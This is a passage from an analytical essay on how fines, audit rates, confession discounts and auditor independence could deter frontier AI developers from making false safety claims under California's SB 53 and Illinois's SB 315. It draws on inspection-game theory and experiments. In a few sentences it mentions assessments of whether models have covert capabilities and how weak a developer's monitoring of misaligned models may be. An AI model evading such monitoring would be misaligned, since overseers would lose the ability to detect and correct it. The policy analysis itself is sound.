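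If a legislature wants to strengthen SB 53 so that fines deter the most valuable lies, it should therefore raise the maximum fine before it pays for audits. Audits could still expose lies to customers and investors, whose reactions the cap on fines doesn't limit.

### The cheapest combination

If large fines did no harm, the cheapest policy would be to set the highest possible fine and audit as few claims as the formula allows. Kaplow and Shavell reach this conclusion for their scheme with confessions, and Becker's argument leads to the same conclusion without them.

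Suppose again that an audit costs $1 million, an invented figure. This should include more than the auditor's fee, because *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that outside reviews can also create security risks and damage a company's reputation. Doubling the fine from $133 million to $267 million saves $500,000 in audit costs per claim, but doubling it from $900 million to $1.8 billion saves only $74,000. Even a modest drawback to very large fines could outweigh the smaller saving.

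Regulators sometimes penalize true claims by mistake. Suppose this happens in 3% of audits of true claims. The audit probability must then be at least B/(0.12 × F), or 9.3% with a fine of $1.8 billion. An honest developer would lose an average of $5 million per claim under every combination of fine and audit probability that just deters lying, because doubling the fine halves the number of audits needed and so halves the number of mistaken penalties.

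Mistakes are also troubling because, if a policy deterred every lie about safety tests, the regulator would collect its enormous fines only from developers that had told the truth. Kaplow and Shavell similarly observe that if every guilty person confesses, everyone whom the authority punishes for a false report is innocent.

The harm from a wrongful fine may grow faster than the fine itself. A mistaken $5 million penalty is an annoyance, while a mistaken $1.8 billion penalty could put people out of work and persuade other developers to publish much less. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) studies this in a model of applicants who can fake the information that a firm uses to accept or reject them. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers smaller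 penalties and more checks. A regulator that worries mainly about its own budget would presumably make the same choice as the firm.

To see how this changes the best policy, suppose that a wrongful $100 million fine does $1 million of harm beyond the payment itself, and that doubling the fine quadruples that harm. These numbers are also invented. The table shows the costs per claim when the regulator audits just enough to deter the $20 million lie.

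| Fine | Share of claims audited | Cost of audits | Harm from wrongful fines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $167 million | 100% | $1,000,000 | $83,000 | $1,083,000 |
| $300 million | 56% | $556,000 | $150,000 | $706,000 |
| $577 million | 29% | $289,000 | $289,000 | $577,000 |
| $1 billion | 17% | $167,000 | $500,000 | $667,000 |
| $1.8 billion | 9.3% | $93,000 | $900,000 | $993,000 |

The cheapest policy is to audit 29% of claims and set the fine at $577 million, about 1% of the developer's revenue. If the lie were worth $40 million, the best fine would still be $577 million, but the regulator would have to audit 58% of claims. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also found in their model that when cheating becomes more profitable, the planner should check more often and keep the penalty the same. Once the regulator is auditing every claim, which in this example happens when the lie is worth about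 $69 million, only a larger fine can deter a more profitable lie.

The exact figure is unreliable because it depends on how much harm wrongful fines do. If they did a tenth as much, the best fine would be about $1.8 billion. But the total cost changes slowly near its minimum, and any fine between $300 million and $1 billion gives a lower total than the fines at either end of the table.

### Paying developers that pass

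Under Border and Sobel's scheme, people whom the auditor finds honest receive a rebate. Kaplow and Shavell note that Mookherjee and Png (1989) also allowed rewards in their model of auditing. A reward for honesty makes lying less attractive, because a liar who is caught loses the reward as well as paying the fine. This is useful when the fine can't go any higher.

Let R be the reward for passing an audit. Liars sometimes pass too, so the reward deters them only to the extent that audits find them out. Lying doesn't pay if

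a × d × (s × F + R) ≥ B

Rewards could in principle overcome SB 53's cap on fines. With a $1 million fine and an audit of every claim, the regulator would have to pay about $66 million for each claim that passed. With a $180 million fine, a $20 million reward would reduce the necessary audit rate from 74% to 61%. That would save $135,000 in audits per claim but add about $12 million in rewards. The authority in Border and Sobel's model can recover the rewards by collecting more from everyone before the audits. An AI regulator could similarly charge a fee for each claim, though developers might respond by making fewer claims.

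Border did not expect rebates to become law. In *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 Caltech magazine article, he doubted that it was fair to "throw the dice" and reward some honest taxpayers but not others. He also thought lawmakers would be reluctant to pay people for doing what they ought to do anyway. Both objections are stronger when the rebate is $66 million and goes to some of the world's richest companies for reporting a test truthfully.

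Smaller rewards seem more practical. When a developer passes an audit, the state could pay for that audit or audit the developer less often for a while. With a $1.8 billion fine, a $1 million reward would barely affect the audit rate needed to deter lying, but it would compensate honest developers for the disruption and might make them more willing to cooperate with auditors.

### Which claims to audit

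The more a lie is worth to a developer, the more often the regulator must audit to deter it. With a $1.8 billion fine, the regulator would have to audit 74% of claims to deter a lie worth $200 million, but only 0.74% to deter one worth $2 million. Suppose that developers publish 100 claims, and that lying would be worth $200 million for five of them and $2 million for the other 95. Deterring every lie with a single audit rate would take 74 audits. If the regulator could tell the two groups apart, it could audit each at its own rate and would need between four and five audits on average.

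Tax authorities can use tax returns to choose whom to audit. According to the Caltech article, Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde found that auditing everyone who reports an income below a cutoff raises more revenue at less cost than auditing returns at random. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2025) estimate that an extra dollar spent auditing US taxpayers in the top 10% by income yields more than $12 in revenue, compared with $5 for the bottom half.

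A statement that a test ran before release contains much less information, because honest and dishonest developers will word it almost identically. The regulator would have to judge the gain from lying using other evidence. A lie is probably worth more if the release was close in time to a competitor's, or if a bad result would have forced the developer to add expensive safeguards. Employee reports and past violations would also help.

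Auditing past offenders more often can deter even firms that face small fines, because a violation today leads to more inspections later. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested this in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. They moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines, based on each participant's record. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the theory predicted.

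Targeting can also go wrong when a developer has several ways to cheat. If the regulator mainly checks whether tests were run, a developer might run them and lie about its safeguards instead. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that an auditor with a fixed number of inspections has to deter all of a cheater's profitable ways to cheat at once, and that finding the best allocation can be computationally very hard when different cheaters have different, overlapping options. Some random audits of supposedly low-risk claims are therefore worth keeping, and they would also show the regulator where it had misjudged the risk.

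Even when all claims are equally risky, a regulator with too few auditors may deter more false claims by concentrating its audits on one group. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, imagine taxpayers who can each gain $100 from a false deduction and face a $1,000 penalty if caught. If the tax authority can audit only 6% of them, the average penalty for cheating is $60 and everyone cheats. If it announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, it can audit 12% of that half. Their average penalty rises to $120, so they stop cheating, while the other half keep cheating.

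Similarly, suppose that developers make 100 claims, a lie about any of them would be worth $20 million, and the regulator can afford only five audits. If the regulator spread the audits over all 100 claims, a liar would pay $13.5 million on average, even with a $1.8 billion fine, and nobody would be deterred. If it announced that it would draw the five audits from a particular 67 claims, the average would rise to just over $20 million for those claims, and they would be true. The public would also know not to believe the other 33, since they would never be audited.

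Lando and Shavell add that concentrating enforcement works only if people know where it is concentrated and can't escape by moving elsewhere. If the regulator concentrated on certain types of claim, developers could easily switch to other types. They couldn't escape this way if it concentrated on certain companies, but exempting the rest from audits would be hard to defend. Concentrating also has no advantage if the authority can buy more enforcement at a constant price, because then it should audit every group at the rate that deters. Few people have the technical expertise to audit a frontier developer, so a new regulator may be unable to buy more audits at a constant price in its first years.

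## What changes if the regulator cannot commit to auditing?

With a $1.8 billion fine, randomly auditing about 7.4% of claims would make lying unprofitable for the developer in the running example, but only if the regulator carries out the audits. Like Townsend's lender, the regulator would rather save the money once everyone is telling the truth. If it audited eight out of 100 claims a year at $1 million per audit, it would spend $8 million and find no false claims. An official with a tight budget might reasonably question that spending, and developers that expect the audits to stop will start lying.

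The 7.4% figure therefore assumes that the regulator can bind itself in advance to an audit rule. Without this commitment, the standard model predicts that some claims will be false however large the fine is.

### The inspection game

Economists call this model the inspection game. The developer chooses between a true and a false claim, and the regulator chooses whether to audit it, each without knowing the other's choice. Let k be the cost of an audit and W the value to the regulator of exposing a false claim, which might include safer releases, better-informed customers and credit from voters. Suppose k is $1 million and W is $50 million, both invented figures, and the fine is $1.8 billion.

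| | Regulator audits | Regulator doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer makes a false claim | Developer: B − d × s × F = −$250 million; regulator: d × W − k = $14 million | Developer: B = $20 million; regulator: 0 |
| Developer makes a true claim | Developer: 0; regulator: −k = −$1 million | Developer: 0; regulator: 0 |

The only stable outcome is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts unpredictably and neither can do better by changing how often it lies or audits. Fixed choices are not stable because if developers always lied, the regulator would audit every claim. Developers would then tell the truth, the regulator would stop auditing, and developers would go back to lying.

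Developers are willing to mix true and false claims only if both pay equally well on average. That happens at the same audit rate as before, a = B/(d × s × F), or 7.4%.

The regulator must likewise get as much from an audit, on average, as it pays. If m is the share of claims that are false, this requires m × d × W = k, so

m = k/(d × W) = 1/(0.3 × 50) = 6.7%

Out of 1,000 claims, about 67 would be false. The regulator would audit 74 claims, at a cost of $74 million. About five of those 74 would be false, and the auditors would expose one or two of them. Exposing them would be worth $74 million to the regulator on average.

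A regulator that could commit to auditing would audit almost exactly the same number of claims as one that could not, but none of those claims would be false. It would have to keep spending on audits after developers had stopped lying, but it would not have to spend more overall.

The fine doesn't appear in the formula for m. If the legislature doubled it to $3.6 billion, developers would at first lie less, so audits would find fewer lies and the regulator would cut them back until it audited only 3.7% of claims. At that point lying would pay as well as before. The share of false claims would still be 6.7%, and auditors would expose half as many of them. To reduce lying, the state would have to make audits cheaper or better at finding lies, or give the regulator more to gain from exposing them. Halving k or doubling d would each cut the share of false claims to 3.3%.

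This result holds only under two conditions. The threat of a guaranteed audit must be enough to deter the developer from lying, so d × s × F must exceed B. An audit must also be worth its cost when the regulator is sure the developer is lying, so d × W must exceed k. If W were below $3.3 million, the regulator would never audit and developers would always lie.

SB 53's $1 million cap fails the first condition, so developers would always misreport. The regulator would then want to audit every claim, since each audit would be worth $14 million more than it cost. The audits would expose 30% of the lies, but developers would keep lying unless customers or investors reacted.

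| Fine | Share of claims audited | Share of claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | 100% |
| $100 million | 100% | 100% |
| $180 million | 74% | 6.7% |
| $1.8 billion | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| $3.6 billion | 3.7% | 6.7% |

In this model, raising the fine past $133 million, the amount that deters a developer who is certain to be audited, greatly reduces lying. Raising it further only saves the regulator money.

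### Does a higher fine really change nothing?

Tsebelis (1990) argued in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* that the usual proposal to reduce crime by raising penalties fails because the police respond by doing less. Becker had treated the chance of punishment as a given, whereas Tsebelis treated it as something the police choose, knowing how criminals are likely to behave.

The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption that W, the value the regulator places on exposing a lie, stays the same when the fine changes. An attorney general who wins a $1.8 billion judgment brings the state more money and gets more publicity than one who wins $180 million. Suppose W is $50 million plus 5% of the average fine that follows. With a $1.8 billion fine, W would be $95 million and the share of false claims would fall to 3.5%. With a $3.6 billion fine, the share would fall to 2.4%. Pradiptyo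 (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split up the payoffs in Tsebelis's game, rebuilt them from empirical studies of criminal justice, and concluded that severe punishment may affect offending after all.

Other critics have changed the assumptions about how the players behave. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually adopt the strategies that have worked best, and argues that the paradox disappears when the population is finite. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, mention the political scientist William Bianco's objection that the person facing inspection might make a deal with the inspector not to offend.

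Rauhut and Junker also tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Participants first earned money in a quiz. The researchers made half of them inspectors and let the others steal from one another for 30 rounds, with new partners each time. For each theft, the thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector could spend 5 points to check one person and received 10 for catching a thief. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half, and a second experiment reversed the order.

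Both stealing and inspections fell as punishment rose. According to the theory, only inspections should have fallen, from 83% to 20%, while people should have stolen half the time at either level of punishment. The table gives the range covering the middle half of the rounds.

| | Theft, low punishment | Theft, high punishment | Inspection, low punishment | Inspection, high punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
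| Theory | 50% | 50% | 83% | 20% |
| Experiment 1 | 54–66% | 33–46% | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Experiment 2 | 64–72% | 44–52% | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Harsher punishment reduced theft by roughly 20 percentage points, and inspectors cut back much less than the theory predicted. Rauhut and Junker concluded that punishment works because people respond partly to their own payoffs instead of calculating what would leave their opponent indifferent. Simulated players whose decisions were about half random matched the results well.

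Companies may be more strategic than the participants in the Leipzig experiment. A frontier developer's lawyers can probably predict a regulator's budget better than a student can predict a stranger's next move, so higher fines might reduce lying by less than they reduced theft in that experiment. The experimental evidence is also mixed. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) describes an earlier experiment, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), as confirming that harsher punishment leads to fewer inspections rather than fewer crimes. The 2015 experiment, with 200 participants, tested the other half of the theory by giving inspectors stronger incentives. Theft fell, as the theory predicts, but inspections also increased, which the theory does not predict.

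Enforcers may even monitor more when penalties are high. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. One member could take about €9 intended for the German Red Cross. Another, the monitor, chose the chance of detecting this, from 25% to 85%, and a higher chance cost more. In some groups a participant chose the fine, and in others a computer drew it at random. Monitors tended to choose a higher chance of detection at higher fines when a participant had chosen the fine, but not when the computer had drawn it.

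This suggests that officials may take a deliberately high fine as a sign that the offence matters. A legislature that raised the fines for false safety claims might then get more audits rather than fewer. The evidence is limited because only four of the 151 groups that could choose a fine chose the highest one. Monitors also earned nothing by catching anyone, so the experiment didn't test how an enforcer behaves when weighing the cost of an audit against a reward.

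Potential offenders in the same experiment took less when the fine was higher, but on average they expected about the same chance of detection at every level of fine. Developers may likewise fail to notice that a regulator has started auditing more, unless the regulator tells them.

Even if the theory predicts the averages correctly, the regulator and developers may never settle at them. In Rauhut and Junker's simulations, players who made no random errors and learned from experience produced large waves of crime and inspection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* applies the game to training one AI model to solve problems and another to check its answers, and finds that the two models would generally not drift towards the mixed equilibrium. Under AI laws, a scandal might prompt a burst of audits, which would make developers more careful. The regulator would then find little, move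 its staff to other work, and face more false claims a few years later.

### Making sure the audits happen

The most direct remedy is for the legislature to require audits, as Illinois has done, so that an agency can't cancel them to save money. But someone still has to act on the auditor's findings. If suing a developer is slow and expensive, the attorney general may be as reluctant to sue as a regulator is to audit. The sanction probability s would then fall, and developers would anticipate that too.

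Some blockchain networks solve this problem by automating punishment. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (Qazi, 2026) studies networks that pay independent providers for services such as data storage. Providers deposit collateral, and software confiscates part of it whenever a provider fails an audit. The threat is always credible because no official has to decide that punishment is worthwhile. An American court would be very unlikely to let software fine an AI developer $1.8 billion without a hearing. But a state could use a public lottery to choose which claims to audit, and require the audits to go ahead unless the legislature voted to stop them.

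Fees on developers could also pay for the audits. Auditing eight claims in 100 would cost $80,000 per claim, averaged over all claims, which is trivial for a company that takes in $164 million a day. But the fee removes the temptation to skip audits only if the regulator can't spend the money on anything else. If it could keep the fee and hire more lawyers, each audit would still use up $1 million that it could have spent on them. The law could instead make the regulator refund whatever it doesn't spend on audits. If that reduced the regulator's own cost per audit to $100,000, mostly in staff time, the share of false claims would fall to 0.7%.

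A regulator could also publish how many audits it carried out each year and what they found. Developers would then know whether it was really auditing, and legislators could ask why if it missed its target. Publication also makes a clean audit more valuable. In the basic game, the regulator gains nothing by confirming that a claim is true, but customers and other governments may well want to know. If each published audit were worth $500,000 to the regulator whatever it found, the share of false claims would halve to 3.3%. If it were worth more than $1 million, the regulator would want to audit even if nobody ever lied, so it would no longer need to commit to auditing.

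Letting the regulator keep part of each fine would increase W. That should reduce lying, just as stronger incentives for inspectors reduced theft in Rauhut's 2015 experiment. But keeping fines would also tempt the regulator to treat ambiguous wording as a lie, a serious drawback because many safety promises are ambiguous.

Rewarding honest developers can increase false claims. Suppose the regulator paid $1 million from its own budget to every developer that passed an audit. Checking a true claim would then cost the regulator $2 million instead of $1 million, so it would audit only if more claims were false, and the share of false claims would rise to about 13%. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) describes the standard prediction that bonuses encourage the violations they are meant to prevent. Its version of the game predicts that fines deter violations, which is possible in a mixed equilibrium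 only if the inspector also gains from a larger fine. Fines were effective in the paper's experiment.

### Auditing past offenders more often

A handful of frontier developers would deal with the same regulator year after year, so both sides would have something to lose. A regulator that skips its audits saves money this year but may face more false claims next year. If the regulator is patient and developers can see whether it audits, that risk may be enough to keep it auditing. An attorney general who expects to leave office soon has less reason to keep auditing.

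The regulator can also use a developer's record against the developer. *Regulatory dealing* describes a puzzle about the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency rarely pursues the violations it sees, and its penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply much of the time. Winston Harrington offered an explanation in 1988, using a model in which the law limits the size of fines.

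As Cason and Gangadharan describe it, the regulator in Harrington's model divides firms into a lenient group with few inspections and a strict group with more inspections and larger fines. If inspectors catch a firm in the lenient group breaking the rules, it pays a fine and moves to the strict group. If they later find it in compliance, it has a chance of moving back. Firms in the strict group may comply even when compliance costs more than the average fine, because they want to return to the lenient group. Harrington calls this extra deterrence enforcement leverage.

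Cason and Gangadharan tested leverage with 114 students at Purdue University. Participants in the strict group faced a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300 experimental dollars, so the average fine was 150. In the version where complying cost 200, the model predicted that everyone in the strict group would comply if inspected participants who had complied had a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group, and that nobody would if the chance was 10%. The actual violation rates were 37% in the first case and 49% in the second.

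In these versions, 86% to 89% of choices in the lenient group were violations, while the model had predicted 100%. This shows why Harrington's scheme also needs commitment. Inspections in the strict group find little because firms there are complying, while most violations happen in the lenient group. A regulator that sent inspectors wherever they would find the most violations would move them to the lenient group, and the threat of strict inspection would disappear.

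Leverage can't make SB 53's fines, capped at $1 million, deter lies worth $20 million. Even if a clean record spared the developer every later fine, it would save at most $150,000 per claim, or $1.5 million over ten claims. But stricter treatment could mean something more expensive than fines. Suppose the regulator audited every claim and made any developer caught lying wait for a ten-day audit before each of its next four releases. Each delay would cost $20 million, for a total of $80 million. Since auditors find 30% of such lies, lying would cost the developer $24 million on average, more than the $20 million it gained. California would need a new law to do this, because SB 53 provides only for fines.

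The threat of delaying later releases deters a developer only to the extent that it cares about those releases. Scholz argues in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* that cooperation between firms and regulators lasts only if firms care enough about future encounters to give up short-term gains and the regulator is both vengeful and forgiving. A developer that believes its next model will decide the race may not care much about delays to later ones.

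Forgiveness matters because audits are sometimes wrong. Cason and Gangadharan note that adding a third group for habitual offenders, one that firms can never leave, could dramatically reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse compliant firms, every firm eventually ends up in that group and the regulator has to inspect all of them every time.

Harrington assumed that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that his results may fail without those assumptions. AI developers differ a great deal, and a regulator can only guess what each would gain from lying. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation for the compliance puzzle, which is that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might similarly overlook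 a late evaluation if the developer tested carefully for biological weapons risks. This might work well, but outsiders would struggle to tell it from favouritism.

### Lower penalties for developers that confess

A discount for confessions saves the cost of audits. Kaplow and Shavell point out that it also gives offenders who report themselves a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. In the running example, a risk-neutral developer would confess and pay a charge of up to $20 million. An executive who would lose their career over a $1.8 billion fine might be willing to pay more.

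The charge can't be much lower than that. If confessing cost $10 million, a developer could skip the test, gain $20 million, confess and keep half the profit. The regulator should also stop accepting confessions once it has chosen a claim for audit, or developers would wait to see whether it chose theirs. If it audits past offenders more often, it shouldn't treat a developer that confesses as harshly as one it catches. In the example with delayed releases, a developer that had to pay $20 million for confessing and then lose $80 million to delays would keep quiet.

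Confessions don't remove the need for commitment. If every noncompliant developer confessed, all the remaining compliance claims would be true and audits of them would find nothing. The regulator would be tempted to stop auditing, and developers would then stop confessing. Without commitment, 6.7% of compliance claims would still be false, because an audit isn't worth its cost to the regulator if the share is any lower. The number of confessions would also depend on whether developers believed the regulator would audit. If they thought the regulator was auditing only 3.7% of claims, not confessing would cost them $10 million on average, and none of them would pay $20 million to confess.

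## How likely is an audit to find a false claim about internal procedures?

In the running example, an audit of a false claim uncovers the falsehood 30% of the time. If this probability, d, were 3%, the fine needed to deter the developer would rise from $133 million to $1.33 billion. No one has measured d well for AI developers, because so few have been through a compliance audit. The best evidence on how to raise d comes from Indian factories, where false reports fell by 80% after a regulator changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

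### What an auditor needs

An auditor needs some trace of a test to check whether it ran before a release. Running a large set of tests uses computing time and leaves output files, entries in job logs and usually messages between the people who discussed the results. If the developer says the test ran in the first week of March and the logs for that week contain no record of it, the auditor has good reason to be suspicious. Other procedures leave much less evidence. A promise that senior managers will weigh the test results before approving a release may produce only one line in the minutes, and an auditor can't tell from that line how long they discussed the results.

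The developer can also say that it lost the logs. Illinois, like California, doesn't require developers to keep them. A small automatic fine for missing logs would make that excuse less attractive.

The auditor also has to see the records. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely, if ever, receive even basic documentation of how a developer trained and deployed a model. An auditor who reads only the developer's published documents can check whether they agree with one another, which the Midas Project could do for free.

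Staff can fill gaps in the records. If five engineers know that the test never ran, and each has a 20% chance of admitting it in a private interview, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will. That assumes they decide independently, but if one engineer keeps quiet for fear of being fired, the others probably will too.

Even with full access, an auditor can't disprove a claim as vague as OpenAI's "We take misalignment seriously", whereas "We ran all 12 biological tests on the final model before release" could be false in several ways that an auditor could check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside groups have mostly made their own assessments instead of verifying companies'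 claims, partly because the claims aren't specific enough. A developer can therefore lower d long before any audit by making vague claims in its framework.

Finally, the auditor has to understand the evidence. A logged test might have used an earlier version of the model, or elicitation too weak to reveal what the model can do. An accountant could confirm the test's date and miss both problems. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI safety.

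### Checking 8 controls out of 20

Auditors rarely have time to check everything. Imagine a developer that has promised 20 controls, meaning procedures such as running a test or reviewing access logs, and is lying about one of them. The auditor picks eight at random and has an 80% chance of spotting the fault if the faulty control is among them. The chance of finding the lie is

8/20 × 0.8 = 0.32

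That is close to the 30% in the running example, even though this auditor is quite good. The 80% could be the product of a 95% chance that the records survive, a 95% chance that the auditor gets to see them and a 90% chance that the auditor notices the problem.

The share of controls sampled should be counted only once in the formula p = a × d × s. If the law requires an audit of the whole company every year, a is 1 and the share sampled is part of d. In the earlier calculations, a regulator picked individual claims, so the share sampled was a.

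If the developer keeps lying about the same control for three years, and the three audits are independent, the chance that at least one of them finds the lie is

1 − (1 − 0.32)³ = 0.69

Yearly audits are independent only if the auditor draws a new random sample each time and any mistakes are also new. Different assumptions give quite different results.

| What happens over three annual audits | Chance of finding the lie |
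|---|---|
| The auditor checks the same eight controls every year | 40% |
| Fresh samples, but a fault missed once is always missed | 63% |
| Fresh samples and independent mistakes | 69% |
| The auditor first checks controls that earlier audits left out | 83% |

The second row would apply if the developer deleted the relevant log or if the same auditor misunderstood the same test each time. Checking the omitted controls first gives the best result, but the developer could then predict part of the third year's sample. An auditor could prevent this by choosing some of each sample at random.

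These figures don't apply to a lie about a single release if each audit covers only that year's releases. Only one audit would then cover the lie in the running example, and the chance of finding it would stay at 32%.

Sampling is more likely to detect widespread neglect than a single lie. If the developer were lying about three of the 20 controls, one audit would have a 70% chance of finding at least one lie. A developer that carries out 19 controls and lies only about the one that would have delayed its launch is much harder to catch.

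If the developer fakes the logs and the auditor detects the fakes only a quarter of the time, the probability of finding the false claim drops from 32% to 10%. With s still at 0.5, the fine needed to deter the $20 million lie rises from $125 million to $400 million. Forgery also creates a risk for the developer, since it usually involves more employees, any of whom might report it.

### Four levels of assurance

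Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, works at AVERI, which promotes frontier AI audits. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. The cost estimates are rough.

| Level | What the auditor does | Cost | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks and largely takes the company's word about the rest | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
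| 2, moderate | Spends months sampling logs, reading decision records and interviewing staff | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, and long-running concealment |
| 3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to models and staff | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4, very high | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

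A level 1 audit would almost certainly miss the lie in the running example, because the auditor would accept the developer's statement that the test ran. A level 2 audit could find it in the logs, unless the developer had forged them. In January 2026, developers had only begun to try level 1 audits. Brundage and colleagues, writing that month, expected level 2 to become feasible in the first half of the year and considered level 3 at least very difficult and level 4 infeasible.

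So the audits available soonest are poor at finding deliberate lies. A regulator that estimated d from the careless errors its auditors caught would set fines too low to deter deliberate liars.

But checking a claim could cost much less than the $1 million used in the earlier calculations. That is about the price of the cheapest level 2 audit of a developer, and if the audit covered eight controls, checking each one would cost $125,000. In the inspection game, where the regulator can't commit to auditing, the share of false claims would fall from 6.7% to 0.3% at that cost if each check had an 80% chance of spotting a fault.

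### What METR could establish about Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm, partly because the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm from many kinds of misbehaviour.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's argument that the risk was low for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".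 After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers learned something about a safeguard that no watchdog could have learned from published documents. But they could judge only whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, not whether the evidence was accurate. There is no sign that Anthropic invented anything. If it had reported a test that never ran, however, the reviewers would have had no logs to check the report against. In a review like this, the chance of detection, d, is close to zero for a false claim about internal procedures unless the claim contradicts something else in the document.

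METR disclosed that Anthropic could also veto publication of the review or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. But readers never hear about reviews that developers veto, so published reviews may be more favourable than average.

METR has since gained much more access. In October, Anthropic gave a six-person METR team almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors have, and kept no veto over publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). For another review in November, METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but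 found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so greater access may not explain the different findings. But a team that can search a company's systems could find out whether a particular test ran, which the October reviewers could not.

### The annual audit in Illinois

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, but Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The audit covers the developer's duty to follow its own framework, its transparency reports and the ban on false statements, so a lie about a skipped test falls within its scope.

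The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet these requirements in the short term (*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

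The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. However, the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and keep them confidential. Some of these limits are sensible, since leaked security details could help someone steal a model. But an auditor who can't copy a log will struggle to compare it with another document a week later, or to defend a finding that the developer disputes. The Act mentions materials but not interviews, although it would be hard to assess internal controls without talking to staff. It also sets no minimum number of claims that the auditor must check.

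In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, recommend improvements where the developer fell short, name the people who did the audit and disclose any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report. Outsiders may learn most from the required description of the methods and the information reviewed. If the auditor reports checking the logs for eight of 20 controls, readers can roughly estimate d.

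Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact only to protect interests such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, not to avoid embarrassment. It must justify its redactions as far as those interests allow. But the audited company makes the redactions itself, before the report reaches the officials who might sue. If those officials ask for access, they again get a redacted version under the Act, so they may need a subpoena to see the rest.

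A dishonest developer could also refuse to be audited, which carries the same fine as lying, up to $1 million for a first violation. If an audit would expose a lie worth $20 million, the developer would save money by refusing the audit, although everyone would notice the missing report.

Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before 2028 to find and fix problems. A trial audit would help honest companies improve their records, but it would also show dishonest companies where auditors look.

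### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the audit's findings, but the auditor may still hope to be hired again the next year.

The Indian state of Gujarat had a similar system for polluting factories from 1996. Each plant hired a private auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. Some of the rules were stricter than Illinois's. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team had to be recertified every two years, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

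*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system had largely failed anyway. Auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit in 29% of audits, and suspiciously many of their readings were just below it. Plants that disclosed a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than proper measurements usually cost. Some auditors presumably took no measurements at all. The regulator assumed that the reports were unreliable and barely used them.

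Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and assigned about half of them at random to a new system, 233 plants according to 3ie, a body that funds impact evaluations. The regulator's scheme changed four things for these plants:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
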